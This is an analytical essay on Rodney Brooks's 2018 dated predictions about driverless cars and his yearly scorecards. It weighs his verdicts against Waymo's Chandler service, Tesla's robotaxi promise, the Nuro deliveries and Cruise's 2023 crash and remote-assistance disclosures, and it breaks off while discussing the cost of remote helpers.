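# Rodney Brooks's 2018 self-driving car predictions and his yearly scorecards

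## What Brooks predicted in 2018 and how he keeps score

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on his blog, covering self-driving cars, artificial intelligence and robotics, and human spaceflight. Eleven of them concern when driverless cars would reach public streets, freeways and parking garages. Brooks promised to score all the predictions publicly every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday, in posts he calls scorecards. He had published eight by January 2026, and in the middle of that year he retired their long central tables because few of the predicted dates were still in the future. The scorecards have readers outside robotics, and the sixth was the subject of the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024).

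Brooks joined the MIT faculty in 1984, directed its AI Lab from 1997 to 2003, and was then the founding director of its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory until 2007, according to the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025). He also started several companies, including iRobot, Rethink Robotics and Robust.AI.

Brooks has a stake in the argument through Robust.AI, whose mobile robots work in warehouses and factories across North America. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) contrasted them with the robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company. Waymo keeps crews who step in when a car needs help, while he wrote that his own robots have "no remote operations". The two businesses do not compete for customers, but Brooks sells robots that need no remote helpers, and several of his verdicts depend on whether a car with remote helpers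 counts as driverless.

### Why he expected a slow arrival

The 2018 post is based on the claim that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after someone shows that it works. To estimate the delay, Brooks asks how much remains to be invented. He considers a technology a very long way off if nobody has demonstrated it even in a laboratory, and still a long way off if only prototypes exist. If versions of it are already widely used and the remaining work is evolutionary, he thinks it may come fairly soon, provided that people want it. Electric cars were "easy" by this standard because manufacturers already had a century of practice with brakes, wipers, seats and steering.

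Brooks argues that even easy things spread slowly. His example is IPv6, the internet addressing standard that engineers had defined by 1996 because the old one was going to run out of addresses. Nothing technical stood in its way, yet about 99% of traffic still used the old standard in 2014. Brooks admitted that, by his own rules of thumb, he would have expected IPv6 to be everywhere by about 2010. His admission shows that he expected his own errors to come from predicting things too early.

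Driverless cars had existed as prototypes for decades. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres along a public freeway at 90 kilometres an hour, with people inside but their hands off the controls. Researchers then spent thirty years improving the driving. Brooks argued that they did much less work on everything else a taxi does, such as picking people up and dropping them off, dealing with passengers who are not drivers, and fitting in with other services and local restrictions. Waymo did not begin sending cars with nobody in them onto public roads in the Phoenix area until the last weeks of 2017. Sensors still cost too much, and regulations and liability rules did not yet exist.

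In 2017 he had written two posts about problems that had gone unaddressed in those thirty years. He expected pedestrians and other drivers to treat an empty car differently from one with a person at the wheel, sometimes rudely. City driving also involves reading temporary signs, getting through streets that are impassable without breaking the law, and dealing with police officers and tow-truck drivers who expect to talk to a driver.

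From this he concluded that driverless cars would not replace human-driven cars one for one. When cars replaced horses, they also brought paved roads, new patterns of ownership, new fuel and eventually suburbs. Brooks expected cities to set aside lanes and zones for driverless cars, keep human drivers out of them, and change the rules on parking and passenger pickup. He expected the first services to run in parts of a few cities, perhaps only at certain hours and in good weather. For a while, the same cars might need hired drivers the rest of the time.

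A reader objected under the post that roughly 32 years also separate the first commercial analogue mobile phones from the iPhone X, and asked why we shouldn't expect an equally large change by 2050. Brooks answered that phones could grow up alongside the existing network without anyone giving anything up. A city has a fixed amount of street, so it must take room from someone to make room for driverless cars. This has to happen city by city, over the protests of residents who see the benefit going to an elite. The answer is a good one if driverless cars need space of their own, but it loses most of its force if they can mix with ordinary traffic, and the forecast then loses one of its main reasons for delay.

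Brooks has kept to the general argument. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), he again starts the timeline of self-driving cars with Dickmanns, whose talk he heard in 1987. Brooks first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. By 2026 he was riding in Waymo's cars in San Francisco, where the fleet was still tiny compared with the number of cars in the city.

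### The business test

In his 2018 post, Brooks wrote that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses" rather than demonstrations, a standard that matters more than any single date. The true test would be whether the owners of driverless taxis, ride services or self-parking garages were making money from them.

On a strict reading, this means that a free pilot, or a paid service that loses a lot of money on each ride, meets none of the milestones. But Brooks did not say whether a service must cover the cost of its rides, repay its development costs or merely look likely to last. Only the row about garages includes the word "profitable", so someone who reads just the table will accept a launch that a reader of the whole post would reject.

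Brooks left a similar gap with the word "driverless." He said he would try to be very precise, and he spent a paragraph defining a flying car, down to the office clothes of the person flying it. But he gave no such definition of a driverless car, and the 2018 post does not mention people who help a car remotely. He did predict that people would claim things he had placed in the future had already happened, and that he would have to argue back.

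### The eleven predictions

Brooks dated his predictions with three labels. NET, "no earlier than", means the event will not happen before the stated year. BY means it will have happened by that year. NIML, "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050. Brooks used NIML for none of the eleven rows on the arrival of driverless cars. In the same table, he did use it for the first accident in which a car has to apply a built-in answer to the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whom to sacrifice when someone must be hit.

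These are the dates as he first published them:

| Prediction | Original date |
|---|---|
| Public freeway lane open only to cars in truly driverless mode | NET 2021 |
| Such a lane where cars communicate, drive closer together and go faster than people may | NET 2024 |
| First taxis without drivers in a major US city, serving only marked stops and only in certain weather and at certain hours | NET 2022 |
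| Such services in 10 major US cities, over a wider area, with cars that also run with drivers at other times | NET 2025 |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 |
| Driverless package delivery vehicles in very restricted parts of a major US city | NET 2023 |
| Profitable garage where cars left at the entrance park themselves in a human-free area | NET 2023 |
| Driverless taxi service in a major US city with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off, even in a restricted area | NET 2032 |
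| Driverless taxis on all streets of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | NET 2035 |
| A major city bans parking and human-driven cars from a sizeable district | NET 2027, BY 2031 |
| Most US cities have most of their downtown under such rules | NET 2045 |

Brooks put ten years between the first restricted taxi service and the first with free choice of stops because he thought stopping wherever a passenger asks, as Uber and Lyft drivers already did, was the hard part. The early service would use marked places, like bus stops, that no other vehicle could use. His date for ten cities depended on the price of sensors, which had to fall until a company could afford to leave them idle while a human drove the car. He thought closing a city district to human drivers would start "a turning of the tide".

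One date has changed since 2018. The scorecards up to January 2021 keep the original NET 2022 for the first restricted taxi service, but those from January 2022 onwards show NET 2021. Brooks (2026) nevertheless wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that he had not altered the text of the first three columns since 2018. The change looks like a copying slip, and it doesn't affect his verdict on that row, because he gave it in January 2022, when both dates had arrived.

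### How a date turns green

Brooks (2019) set out the colours in his first review, *Predictions Scorecard*. Green marks a date that he got right. Red marks one that was too pessimistic, because the event came sooner than he had allowed. Blue marks one that was too optimistic, such as a BY year that ended without the event. He wrote that he "may" also use a paler blue for NET dates that had turned green but whose events still had not happened years later. He first did so in January 2022, for the dedicated freeway lane. Brooks (2025) added a verdict of "hemming and hawing" for things that appear to have happened but fall short of what companies had promised, mostly because humans are still helping out of sight.

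The self-parking garage, NET 2023, shows how the main rule works. If a profitable one had opened in 2021, Brooks would have had to colour the date red. The date turned green on 1 January 2023 because none had opened by then. It stays green whether the first opens in 2024 or nobody ever builds one, since a NET date doesn't predict that the event will happen.

Ten of the eleven rows have only a NET date, so no delay can make them wrong. The other row, on a city district closed to human drivers, also has a BY date. Its NET date of 2027 works like the others, but the BY prediction will be wrong if no major city has such a district by the end of 2031.

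The NET ("no earlier than") dates are still meaningful. Each one is a bet against people who expect the event sooner, and its value depends on how many such people there were and how seriously others took them. Many people expected driverless taxis sooner than Brooks did. If a large driverless taxi service that let riders choose their stops freely had been operating in 2021, one of his dates would have been wrong by eleven years.

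### The forecasts he was answering

Brooks (2024) wrote that he made his predictions in reaction to a set of industry forecasts, none of which he believed. He shows them on a slide he made for talks. Brooks (2020), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, dated this snapshot of the forecasts to 27 March 2017, and he later named a driverless-future website as its source. He says the forecasts were for Level 4 or Level 5 cars. On the scale of the engineering body SAE, a Level 4 system does all the driving within set limits of place and conditions, with no human needed to take over, and a Level 5 system does the same without those limits.

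The list that appears to be his source, Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*, shows how optimistic the industry was. Sergey Brin of Google said in 2012 that the company's driverless car would be on the market by 2018. Audi announced in 2014 that its next A8 limousine would be fully autonomous in 2017. Elon Musk said in 2015 that a fully autonomous Tesla would be ready by 2018, with regulators' approval one to three years later. In 2016 Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, promised vehicles without steering wheels or pedals by 2021, for fleets that would sell rides.

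Ford's forecast mattered because, as MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* pointed out, such forecasts had until then come from Silicon Valley, and the big carmakers knew how to mass-produce cars and had the most to lose if things went wrong. Brooks did not have to search for extreme cases. Nextgov's *A Timeline of When Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road* (2017), a press survey from the same month as his snapshot, lists Toyota and Nissan at 2020 and BMW and Ford at 2021. It also shows that companies used the word "autonomous" loosely. Toyota used it for cars that could join and leave a highway and change lanes without the driver's input, which is well short of Level 4.

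Brooks reported that by January 2026, eighteen of the twenty forecasts on the slide had fallen due and none had come true, even late. Some of the forecasters had given up well before then. In 2014, Daimler's chairman, Dieter Zetsche, gave 2025 as a possible date for cars that need no human intervention, but in November 2019 the company's new chief executive, Ola Källenius, announced a "reality check". Brooks (2023) recorded in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* that Ford and Volkswagen had shut their joint venture, Argo, after spending $3.6 billion.

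His totals for the slide do not match from year to year. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, counted 21 forecasts, twelve of them past their date. Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, counted 17 out of 23 past their date, and he used the same figures in January 2024. In January 2026 he counted 18 out of 20. The mismatch is harmless because all these counts are consistent with the same six forecasts due after 2021: one for 2024, from Jaguar Land Rover, three for 2025 and two for later years. The counts differ only over the older entries, probably because some forecasters named two dates. The start-up nuTonomy, for instance, promised taxis in Singapore by 2018 and in ten cities by 2020, so counting dates gives a higher total than counting forecasts.

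The zero is less certain than the totals because it depends on what counts as a self-driving car. Most of the forecasts failed by any standard. Audi, for example, did not sell a fully autonomous A8 in 2017. But the Driverless Future list includes a remark by Richard Holman of General Motors that most of the industry expected self-driving cars to be on the road by 2020 or sooner. In October 2020 Waymo opened its service in Chandler, Arizona, to the public, with no driver in the car and remote staff monitoring it. If those cars count as self-driving, the forecast Holman described came true.

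## The early scorecards: Waymo in Arizona, Tesla's promise, and separate lanes and garages

Waymo's service in Chandler is a test of Brooks's dates as well as the industry's. He had predicted that no driverless taxi service would start in a major US city before 2022, even one with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours. Waymo opened its service to the public almost fifteen months before 2022 began. If the service counts, Brooks's prediction was wrong, yet in January 2022 he called the prediction correct.

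### Why Brooks would not count Chandler

In January 2019, every self-driving service that companies had announced still had a safety driver, an employee in the car who could take over. Some were shuttle buses on fixed routes, and the taxi services accepted only a few pre-approved passengers. In a comment he reprinted a year later, Brooks (2020) wrote that the real arguments would start once a service went truly driverless, meaning that it had no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely".

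During 2019 Waymo began carrying passengers with no employee on board in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb of about a quarter of a million people. The service had grown from a few hundred approved riders to 1,500 a month, and had given about 100,000 rides in total. Brad Templeton, a consultant who had worked on Google's car project in its early days, made these driverless rides his top story of the year in *Robocars 2019 Year In Review* (Templeton, 2020). He thought people did not realise how confident a large company's lawyers and engineers had to be before they would accept that risk.

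Brooks agreed that it was "a big step forward", but he did not count it. Chandler was the 84th largest city in the country, and he doubted that most Americans would think of it as a major one. The public could not yet use the service. Waymo barred its riders from talking about what went wrong, so outsiders could not tell how well the cars worked. The cars stopped running when it rained, which is when people most want taxis. A "remote human safety driver" watched every ride, although one person could watch more than one car.

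Rain does not belong on this list, because his prediction was explicitly about a service with weather restrictions. The objection about public access stopped applying in October 2020, when Waymo let anyone in the area hail a car.

Brooks's remaining objections in January 2021 concerned the remote staff and the size of the service. He cited a news story that announced a fully driverless taxi but mentioned a few sentences later that the cars "still have remote overseers". Waymo would not say whether each overseer looked after more than one car, so outsiders could not tell whether its taxis used less human labour than ordinary ones. Brooks also wrote that Waymo was aiming for only 100 rides a week by the end of 2020. That is hard to reconcile with the 1,500 monthly riders he had reported a year earlier, unless most of the earlier rides had a safety driver on board.

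### Nine questions for reporters

Brooks thought technology reporters did not question companies' claims enough. According to a December 2020 headline, Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, was testing fully driverless cars in San Francisco. Every car had an employee in the passenger seat who could stop it, and a second employee monitored it from elsewhere. Brooks responded with nine questions for reporters to ask any company making such an announcement.

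He wanted them to ask whether an employee in the car can stop it or take over. He also wanted them to ask whether a remote person can do the same, even if only by ordering a stop or setting a point for a stuck car to drive to, and how many cars that person monitors today. Other questions were whether a chase car follows to prevent rear-end collisions, and whether anyone in it can stop the car in front. He also told them to ask about hours of operation, bad weather, and which streets the cars avoid. To compare the service with an ordinary taxi, he suggested asking whether the car can pick people up anywhere and pull forward another three metres on request, and whether passengers can change the destination, get out early, and talk to the car itself, not just to a remote employee.

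These are good questions for reporters to ask, and a year later Brooks had seen some of the savvier ones asking similar questions. They are less useful for testing his prediction, because it already included limits on hours, weather and area. A company could admit to all of these limits and still have proved him wrong.

The question about remote staff is also stricter than his comment of January 2019. Someone who sets a point for a stuck car to drive to isn't operating the car the way someone steering it over a video link is. In January 2022 he wrote that four years earlier "self driving" had meant having no one in the loop at a company office. Many people may have understood it that way, but his 2018 post doesn't say so. The ban on remote operation dates from before Waymo's public launch, which counts in his favour. After Waymo had cars that might otherwise have qualified, he extended the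 ban to people who only watch and advise.

### Was he right to call it correct?

In January 2022 Brooks wrote that a driverless taxi service "still didn't happen in any meaningful way, even in Chandler", and he coloured his predicted date green. He noted that the cars were in constant contact with staff, that rescue vehicles sometimes brought out a human driver, and that there were too few rides for the service to be "anything but a giant cash drain". He now expected the date to prove wildly optimistic.

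The remote staff are the weakest of his grounds. In replies to readers in January 2020, Templeton wrote that Waymo's cars did not need a constant connection, and that remote staff helped in complicated situations where there was time to think but did not step in to prevent crashes. If so, nobody was operating the cars remotely, and Chandler passes the test Brooks set in 2019. Templeton guessed that perhaps 0.5% of cars would need such help at any one time, which would let one employee cover many cars. He admitted that Waymo had not disclosed how often its cars needed help or how many staff it had per car, so neither he nor Brooks had the numbers to settle the point.

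Brooks has a stronger case about the city. Few people would call Chandler a major US city, although it borders Phoenix, the country's fifth largest. Someone who thinks of the suburb as part of greater Phoenix would count it. Chandler would also count toward one of his later predictions, which covers 50 of the 100 biggest US cities.

Brooks's best argument is the business test from his 2018 post, since there is no sign that Waymo's Chandler service was covering its costs by the end of 2021. Even Templeton, who thought nobody else was close to Waymo, called the service a pilot and wrote that Waymo charged for rides "but not because they need the money". Other companies were giving up. In December 2020 Uber gave Aurora its self-driving division and $400 million in cash. Brooks described this as selling the division for minus $400 million, though Uber also received a stake in Aurora.

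So the green is justified if the whole 2018 post counts. On the table alone, there is a decent case that Waymo beat the date, and the main point against it is the status of Chandler. Brooks argued mostly from the remote staff, but the business test would have been a stronger defence because he had written it down before any of this happened.

The mid-2026 post still gives this date as NET 2021, a copying error for NET 2022, though Brooks describes the dates there as the original ones. The error would matter only if a qualifying service had started during 2021, because that would have contradicted the original prediction but not the altered one. No qualifying service started that year. Waymo's public service had started before 2021, and the passenger in Cruise's first driverless pickup in San Francisco, late in 2021, was a Cruise employee.

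### A million robotaxis

On 23 April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have "one million robo-taxis" on the road in 2020, and that rides in them would cost much less than Uber or Lyft. Brooks and Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google's business in China, agreed on Twitter that they would eat every Tesla robo-taxi on the road at the end of 2020. In January 2021 Brooks reported that there were none. The count was still zero in January 2022, and a year later Brooks called it "solidly zero".

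Meanwhile, Musk kept making new promises. In July 2020 he predicted that Tesla would reach Level 5 by the end of the year, and in December he predicted full autonomy for 2021.

Tesla's cars still needed a driver at the wheel, so scoring its promise doesn't depend on how one treats remote staff or the size of a city. At the end of 2019 Templeton judged that Tesla had the best driver-assistance product available but was a very long way from a car that could run empty. He expected the software it sold as "Full Self Driving" to be a version of the same product for city streets, with a driver paying attention. In January 2022 Brooks noted that Tesla, under pressure from regulators, had just agreed to stop drivers from playing video games on the car's screen while it was moving. That restriction would hardly have been necessary if the car were driving itself.

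Brooks was right, but it was an easy judgement. Templeton reported that most of the industry was sceptical too, and the promise was not among those that Brooks had answered in 2018. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks (2025) wrote that Waymo and Amazon's Zoox would decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the US and that "no one else matters". But in his January 2025 scorecard, he admitted that he "got suckered" by Musk's idea that Tesla owners' cars would soon double as driverless taxis.

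### Lanes of their own

Brooks expected the people who run roads and car parks to help driverless cars get started by keeping human drivers out of their way, and several of his 2018 predictions depend on this idea. Nothing he described had happened by the dates he gave, so he has scored all of those dates as correct, but some of his claims about a lack of activity were wrong.

Brooks began with freeways, predicting that the first lane reserved for driverless cars would come no earlier than 2021. He thought it would probably be the left lane of Highway 101 between San Francisco and Silicon Valley. People would drive to the lane themselves and then let the car take over. In January 2021 he called himself "technically correct" and observed that no one seemed to be working on such a lane. A year later, builders were turning the left lanes of 101 into a toll lane with nothing in it to help driverless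 cars, and he recoloured the date as too optimistic.

The second freeway prediction, NET 2024, was for a lane where cars communicate, drive closer together and go faster than human drivers are allowed to. In January 2024 Brooks called that correct as well, and added that there were "no plans anywhere for infrastructure to communicate with cars", although some start-ups were looking at the idea. The claim about plans was wrong, because Michigan had announced a project in 2020 to build a corridor for connected and automated vehicles between Detroit and Ann Arbor. China was also building expressways with roadside sensors and lanes intended for automated cars, including one from Beijing to the new city of Xiong'an.

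Neither project meets his wording. The Michigan project is open to ordinary drivers, and the Chinese expressways are not known to let driverless cars travel closer together and faster than human drivers are allowed to. Even if a Chinese lane had excluded human drivers, it would not have contradicted the first prediction, because the Xiong'an expressway only began to open in 2021.

### Deliveries in Houston

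Brooks came closest to being wrong with his prediction that dedicated driverless vehicles would not deliver packages in even a very restricted part of a major US city before 2023. In January 2022 he reported that no such vehicles were delivering packages anywhere. He knew of some food robots on campuses, but "nothing close to delivering packages on city streets".

Brooks had overlooked Nuro, which makes small delivery vehicles with no room for a person. A year earlier he had described it as the only company that said it had tested driverless vehicles in California without a chase car. In April 2021 Nuro and Domino's started using one of these vehicles to deliver pizzas in Houston, the fourth largest city in the US. It delivered from a single branch to customers nearby, so the area was certainly very restricted.

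Brooks could say that a pizza is not a "package", since he distinguished food robots from package delivery, but this defence is weak because the vehicle was driving on city streets and could just as well have carried a parcel. The business test is again a better defence. Houston was a small trial, and Nuro later cut its staff and turned to licensing its driving software to other companies. In January 2023 Brooks called the prediction correct and cited Amazon, which had just abandoned its own attempt at driverless delivery. Amazon's retreat is good evidence that the work was hard and expensive, but it doesn't show whether Nuro had already done what Brooks said would not happen.

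### Cars that park themselves

Brooks also predicted the self-parking garage for NET 2023, and the closest case came only weeks before the deadline. He had specified a profitable, human-free garage for certain brands of car. In January 2022 he saw no progress. In January 2023 he wrote that Tesla's driving system was probably good enough to do it, but that no one seemed to be trying.

Tesla had tried something similar in 2019 with Smart Summon, a feature that brings a parked car across a car park to its owner. Templeton thought it was not very useful, and reported that it hesitated and sometimes made mistakes that damaged cars. The software had improved by the time Brooks wrote three years later, but these problems suggest that even slow driving among parked cars was harder than Brooks assumed.

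A better counterexample comes from Germany, where the authorities approved a system from Bosch and Mercedes-Benz in late 2022 for commercial use in a garage at Stuttgart airport. The driver gets out near the entrance, and sensors in the building help guide the car to a space. This is very close to what Brooks described, including the limit on brands and the communication between car and building that he had said it would need. His wording doesn't restrict the prediction to the US.

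His date holds because the prediction included the words "human free" and "profitable". Other drivers were also using the garage, and a service for a few Mercedes models could not have shown a profit in the few weeks before 2023. But he was wrong that no one was trying, and if the approval had come two years earlier, he would have had to check whether the garage was profitable before colouring the date green.

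### Districts without human drivers

The last of these predictions is that a major city would close a sizeable district to parking and human drivers. It is the only one with two dates, NET 2027 and BY 2031. Brooks reasoned that without human drivers, the cars could coordinate with each other or take instructions from a central system without having to guard against a bad driver.

In his mid-2026 post, Brooks scored the first date as correct six months early because no city, "except perhaps Singapore", had even considered the idea. This carried little risk, since a city that had not begun to plan such a ban was not going to impose one by the end of the year. He described the second date as "in grave danger" and urged Singapore on. That date is BY 2031 in his table and 2032 in his text, which amount to the same deadline if he meant before 2032 starts.

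### The admission of hubris

Brooks had often accused the car industry of hubris. In January 2022 he cited an example from the historian Peter Norton's book *Autonorama*. At the 1939 World's Fair, General Motors promised autonomous vehicles by 1960, and at the 1964 fair it promised them again. Brooks also accused himself of hubris, for assuming that other people would see the merits of reserved freeway lanes and self-parking garages as he did. He was now sure that neither was going to happen at all. He thought the prospect of cars that could drive anywhere, rather than any technical obstacle, had drawn everyone away from these simpler projects. Since no one was working on them, he asked, "do I really deserve credit for predicting they wouldn't happen for a while?"

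Brooks deserves a little credit. Predicting a delay has little merit when nobody is working on something, because hardly anybody expects it soon. But the projects he overlooked help his case. People in Stuttgart and Michigan were trying, and when his dates arrived they still had not produced what he described.

His explanation for the lack of interest is less convincing. He blamed the excitement over self-driving cars for the disappearance of efforts like the National Automated Highway System Consortium, which in 1997 was working on freeways that would help cars drive themselves. But the US government stopped supporting the consortium soon afterward, about a decade before Google started its car project in January 2009.

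A simpler reason follows from Brooks's advice to robot builders to avoid products that require customers to alter their buildings. He says alterations add cost and delay and make the decision to buy much harder. The same reasoning applies to roads. A highway authority has little reason to give up a lane before there are cars to use it, and a carmaker can't sell many cars that drive themselves only in such a lane until the lane exists. Brooks nevertheless argued in January 2025 that smart roads would have been the better choice, because cars could have shared the sensors in the road at a fraction of today's cost per car. He may be right about the cost per car, but someone would have had to pay for the roads before the cars could use them.

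Waymo avoided this problem in Chandler, where its cars relied on detailed maps and drove in ordinary traffic, with no lanes or districts set aside for them. Brooks had expected a long delay partly because he thought every city would have to take space from somebody to make room for driverless cars.

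## Cruise's 2023 disclosure and the dispute over remote human help

San Francisco did not reserve any streets for driverless cars either. Vanian (2022) reported in *Why Cruise's self-driving cars are still in first gear* that Cruise had opened a driverless taxi service there in February 2022, after testing it on employees. Brooks took his first three rides late on the evening of 26 May 2022. Nobody sat in the driver's seat, and he accepted the rides as truly driverless. He saw them as the first visible progress towards driverless cars in a densely packed city.

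In December 2022 Cruise (2022) asked California's regulators to let it carry passengers around the clock, at up to 35 miles an hour, with an initial fleet of 100 cars. Brooks took roughly three dozen more rides in 2023, first in a free test programme and then as a paying customer. In *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part III*, Brooks (2023) described the service as clearly worse than Uber. He sometimes waited more than twenty minutes before the car drove past him and cancelled. The service would never pick him up at his house. Once the car stopped so far down the street that he had to run after it, and when he caught up, a person's voice from the car asked whether he was having trouble with the unlock button.

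On 19 October 2023, during Brooks's last ride with Cruise, the car froze in an intersection in the path of an oncoming car, whose driver braked hard enough to avoid a collision. Two days later, in *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I*, Brooks (2023) wrote of his "real fear". He suspected that Cruise had programmed its cars to stop dead when a crash looked likely, so that nobody could blame the cars for causing it. He had seen reports of similar incidents, but he was guessing about the motive.

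### The crash and the end of the service

By then Cruise was already in trouble over a crash on 2 October. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. A human driver hit a pedestrian at about 22 miles an hour and fled. The impact sent her into the lane of a Cruise car, which hit her at nearly 19 miles an hour and ran over her. The car stopped, but about a twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. It dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

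Brooks thought that a human driver would most likely have hit her too. But Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the car could have avoided her completely by braking when she entered its lane, about three quarters of a second before the impact.

Nobody was continuously supervising the car remotely. Remote staff in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then. Koopman argued that the car should have needed their approval before moving again. In this case, more remote help would probably have made the car safer.

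On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a safety driver. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave several grounds, including that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. KQED's *California DMV pumps the brakes on Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco* reported that the company had failed to disclose full details of the crash. Cruise stopped its services everywhere, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November.

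On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work. It blamed the time and money needed to expand the business, and growing competition. Cruise had cost GM about $10 billion. GM's reasons fit the business test Brooks had set in 2018, though it did not mention remote staff.

### What Cruise disclosed

On 3 November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise had employed 1.5 workers for every car, and that they had intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Half of Cruise's 400 cars were in San Francisco. According to the story, staff often had to do something "to remotely control a car" after it signalled a problem.

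Vogt replied the next day that the cars were receiving remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time. He explained that the newspaper's figure was how often a car opened a request. The cars resolved many of these requests themselves before anyone looked, and many others only needed a quick confirmation, though sometimes staff guided the car through a tricky situation. He believed that the staffing figure included people who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars. A company spokesperson then said that a session typically took place every four to five miles and that there was one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*.

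The newspaper and Vogt can both be right if a car averages 10 miles an hour in city traffic and each request lasts about 20 to 70 seconds on average. At that speed, the car takes 15 minutes to drive 2.5 miles and 30 minutes to drive 5. Two per cent of 15 minutes is 18 seconds, and 4% of 30 minutes is 72 seconds.

The staffing figures are also consistent. At one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, the 200 cars in San Francisco needed 10 to 13 assistants on duty. Filling one post around the clock takes four or five full-time employees, so Cruise needed perhaps 40 to 65 assistants in total. The newspaper's ratio implies about 300 workers for those cars, so most of them must have been doing something other than remote assistance, as Vogt said.

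In his January 2024 scorecard, Brooks (2024) quoted Vogt's reply in full but did not account for the correction about staffing. He wrote of "an army of people, 1.5 persons per car" who stepped in remotely. A little earlier, he had also erred in Cruise's favour by writing that people were intervening in almost 5% of rides. Vogt's percentage was a share of driving time, and with a request every four or five miles, the share of rides with at least one request must have been far higher.

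Brooks wrote of Cruise's service, "THIS IS NOT DRIVERLESS", and he assumed the same of Waymo unless it clearly stated otherwise. He said he was embarrassed because he had believed that nobody was monitoring the cars. He wrote that everyone he talked to in San Francisco had thought so too, because the cars were so bad in certain ways, such as blocking traffic for half an hour with nobody apparently sorting them out.

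Cruise fooled Brooks, which is a little surprising because he had written about Waymo's remote overseers three years earlier and someone had spoken to him through a Cruise car. But Cruise had not advertised how often remote staff helped its cars, so he could know that the staff existed without knowing that they stepped in every few miles.

### Advice and control

The newspaper's phrase about controlling a car remotely blurred an important distinction. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an interview about the new edition of SAE's standard, gives the example of a driverless car that can get past a double-parked vehicle only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. The car signals a person in the company's operations centre.

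With remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates the car to get it around an obstacle. With remote assistance, the person looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a path. The car's software then compares the suggestion with what its sensors detect, and follows it, waits or rejects it. Waymo's February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

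The distinction between remote driving and remote advice matters most when the connection is slow. A remote driver who sees the road late may steer into something. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on answers from seven companies, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car that is only waiting for advice can still brake for a pedestrian. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that if a truck's request went unanswered, the truck would do something safe by itself, such as pull off the freeway.

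Tesla lets remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo says it does not use remote drivers, but it has a tool that lets staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour. Waymo had used the tool only in training.

In January 2024 Brooks wrote that Cruise had "human drivers" for situations its cars could not handle. This overstated the humans' role if Cruise described its system accurately. A year later Brooks (2025) wrote that the human inputs were "advice that overrides some of the algorithms" rather than direct control of the steering wheel, brakes and accelerator.

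### Does remote help rule out Level 4?

Brooks still thought the companies had fallen short. In January 2026, he wrote of cars that call on remote humans, "That is not what level 4 promises." He cited SAE's chart of the levels, under which no human will need to take over at Level 4.

SAE's own definitions don't support him, because they allow a car that works as Vogt described to be Level 4. Under SAE's standard, J3016, a Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a stable stop without help. The standard defines remote assistance as information or advice that a distant human provides in response to a particular event so that the trip can continue. Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems with more clarity* (2021) explains that the assistant does not take control of the vehicle and that SAE does not count remote driving as automated driving. BSI (2023),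 the British standards body, adapted SAE's definition and added that remote assistance excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention.

In Brooks's defense, SAE added the two terms only in 2021 (SAE Update, 2021), so he could not have consulted them when he made his predictions. The SAE interview also described the distinction as particularly important to companies developing driverless vehicles for limited urban areas. These companies had an interest in a definition that let them keep their remote helpers.

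Advice and driving are also harder to separate than the definitions suggest. J3016 counts planning a manoeuvre as part of driving, and a person who tells a car to turn left instead of right seems to be doing some of that planning. SAE answers that the car still works out how to make the turn and whether it is safe. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed text for United Nations vehicle rules, has the same difficulty. It describes a system that needs support for "tactical functions" while doing the entire driving task, and calls this a developing area.

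Remote advice can lead a car to break the law even when the car does its own steering and braking. Every company assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

Level 4 also requires less than Brooks thinks. A Level 4 car that cannot continue only has to reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that, despite the name, this means a stable stop, which need not be the least risky option. A car could stop in a busy street, wait for advice and still be Level 4. Passengers who heard "driverless" in 2017 probably expected more, and Brooks's argument is stronger when he appeals to those expectations than when he appeals to the standard.

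### Do the helpers cost too much?

Brooks also argues that companies wanted driverless taxis so they would not have to pay drivers, and that every person they pay to help a car reduces that saving. This is obviously true, so the question is by how much.

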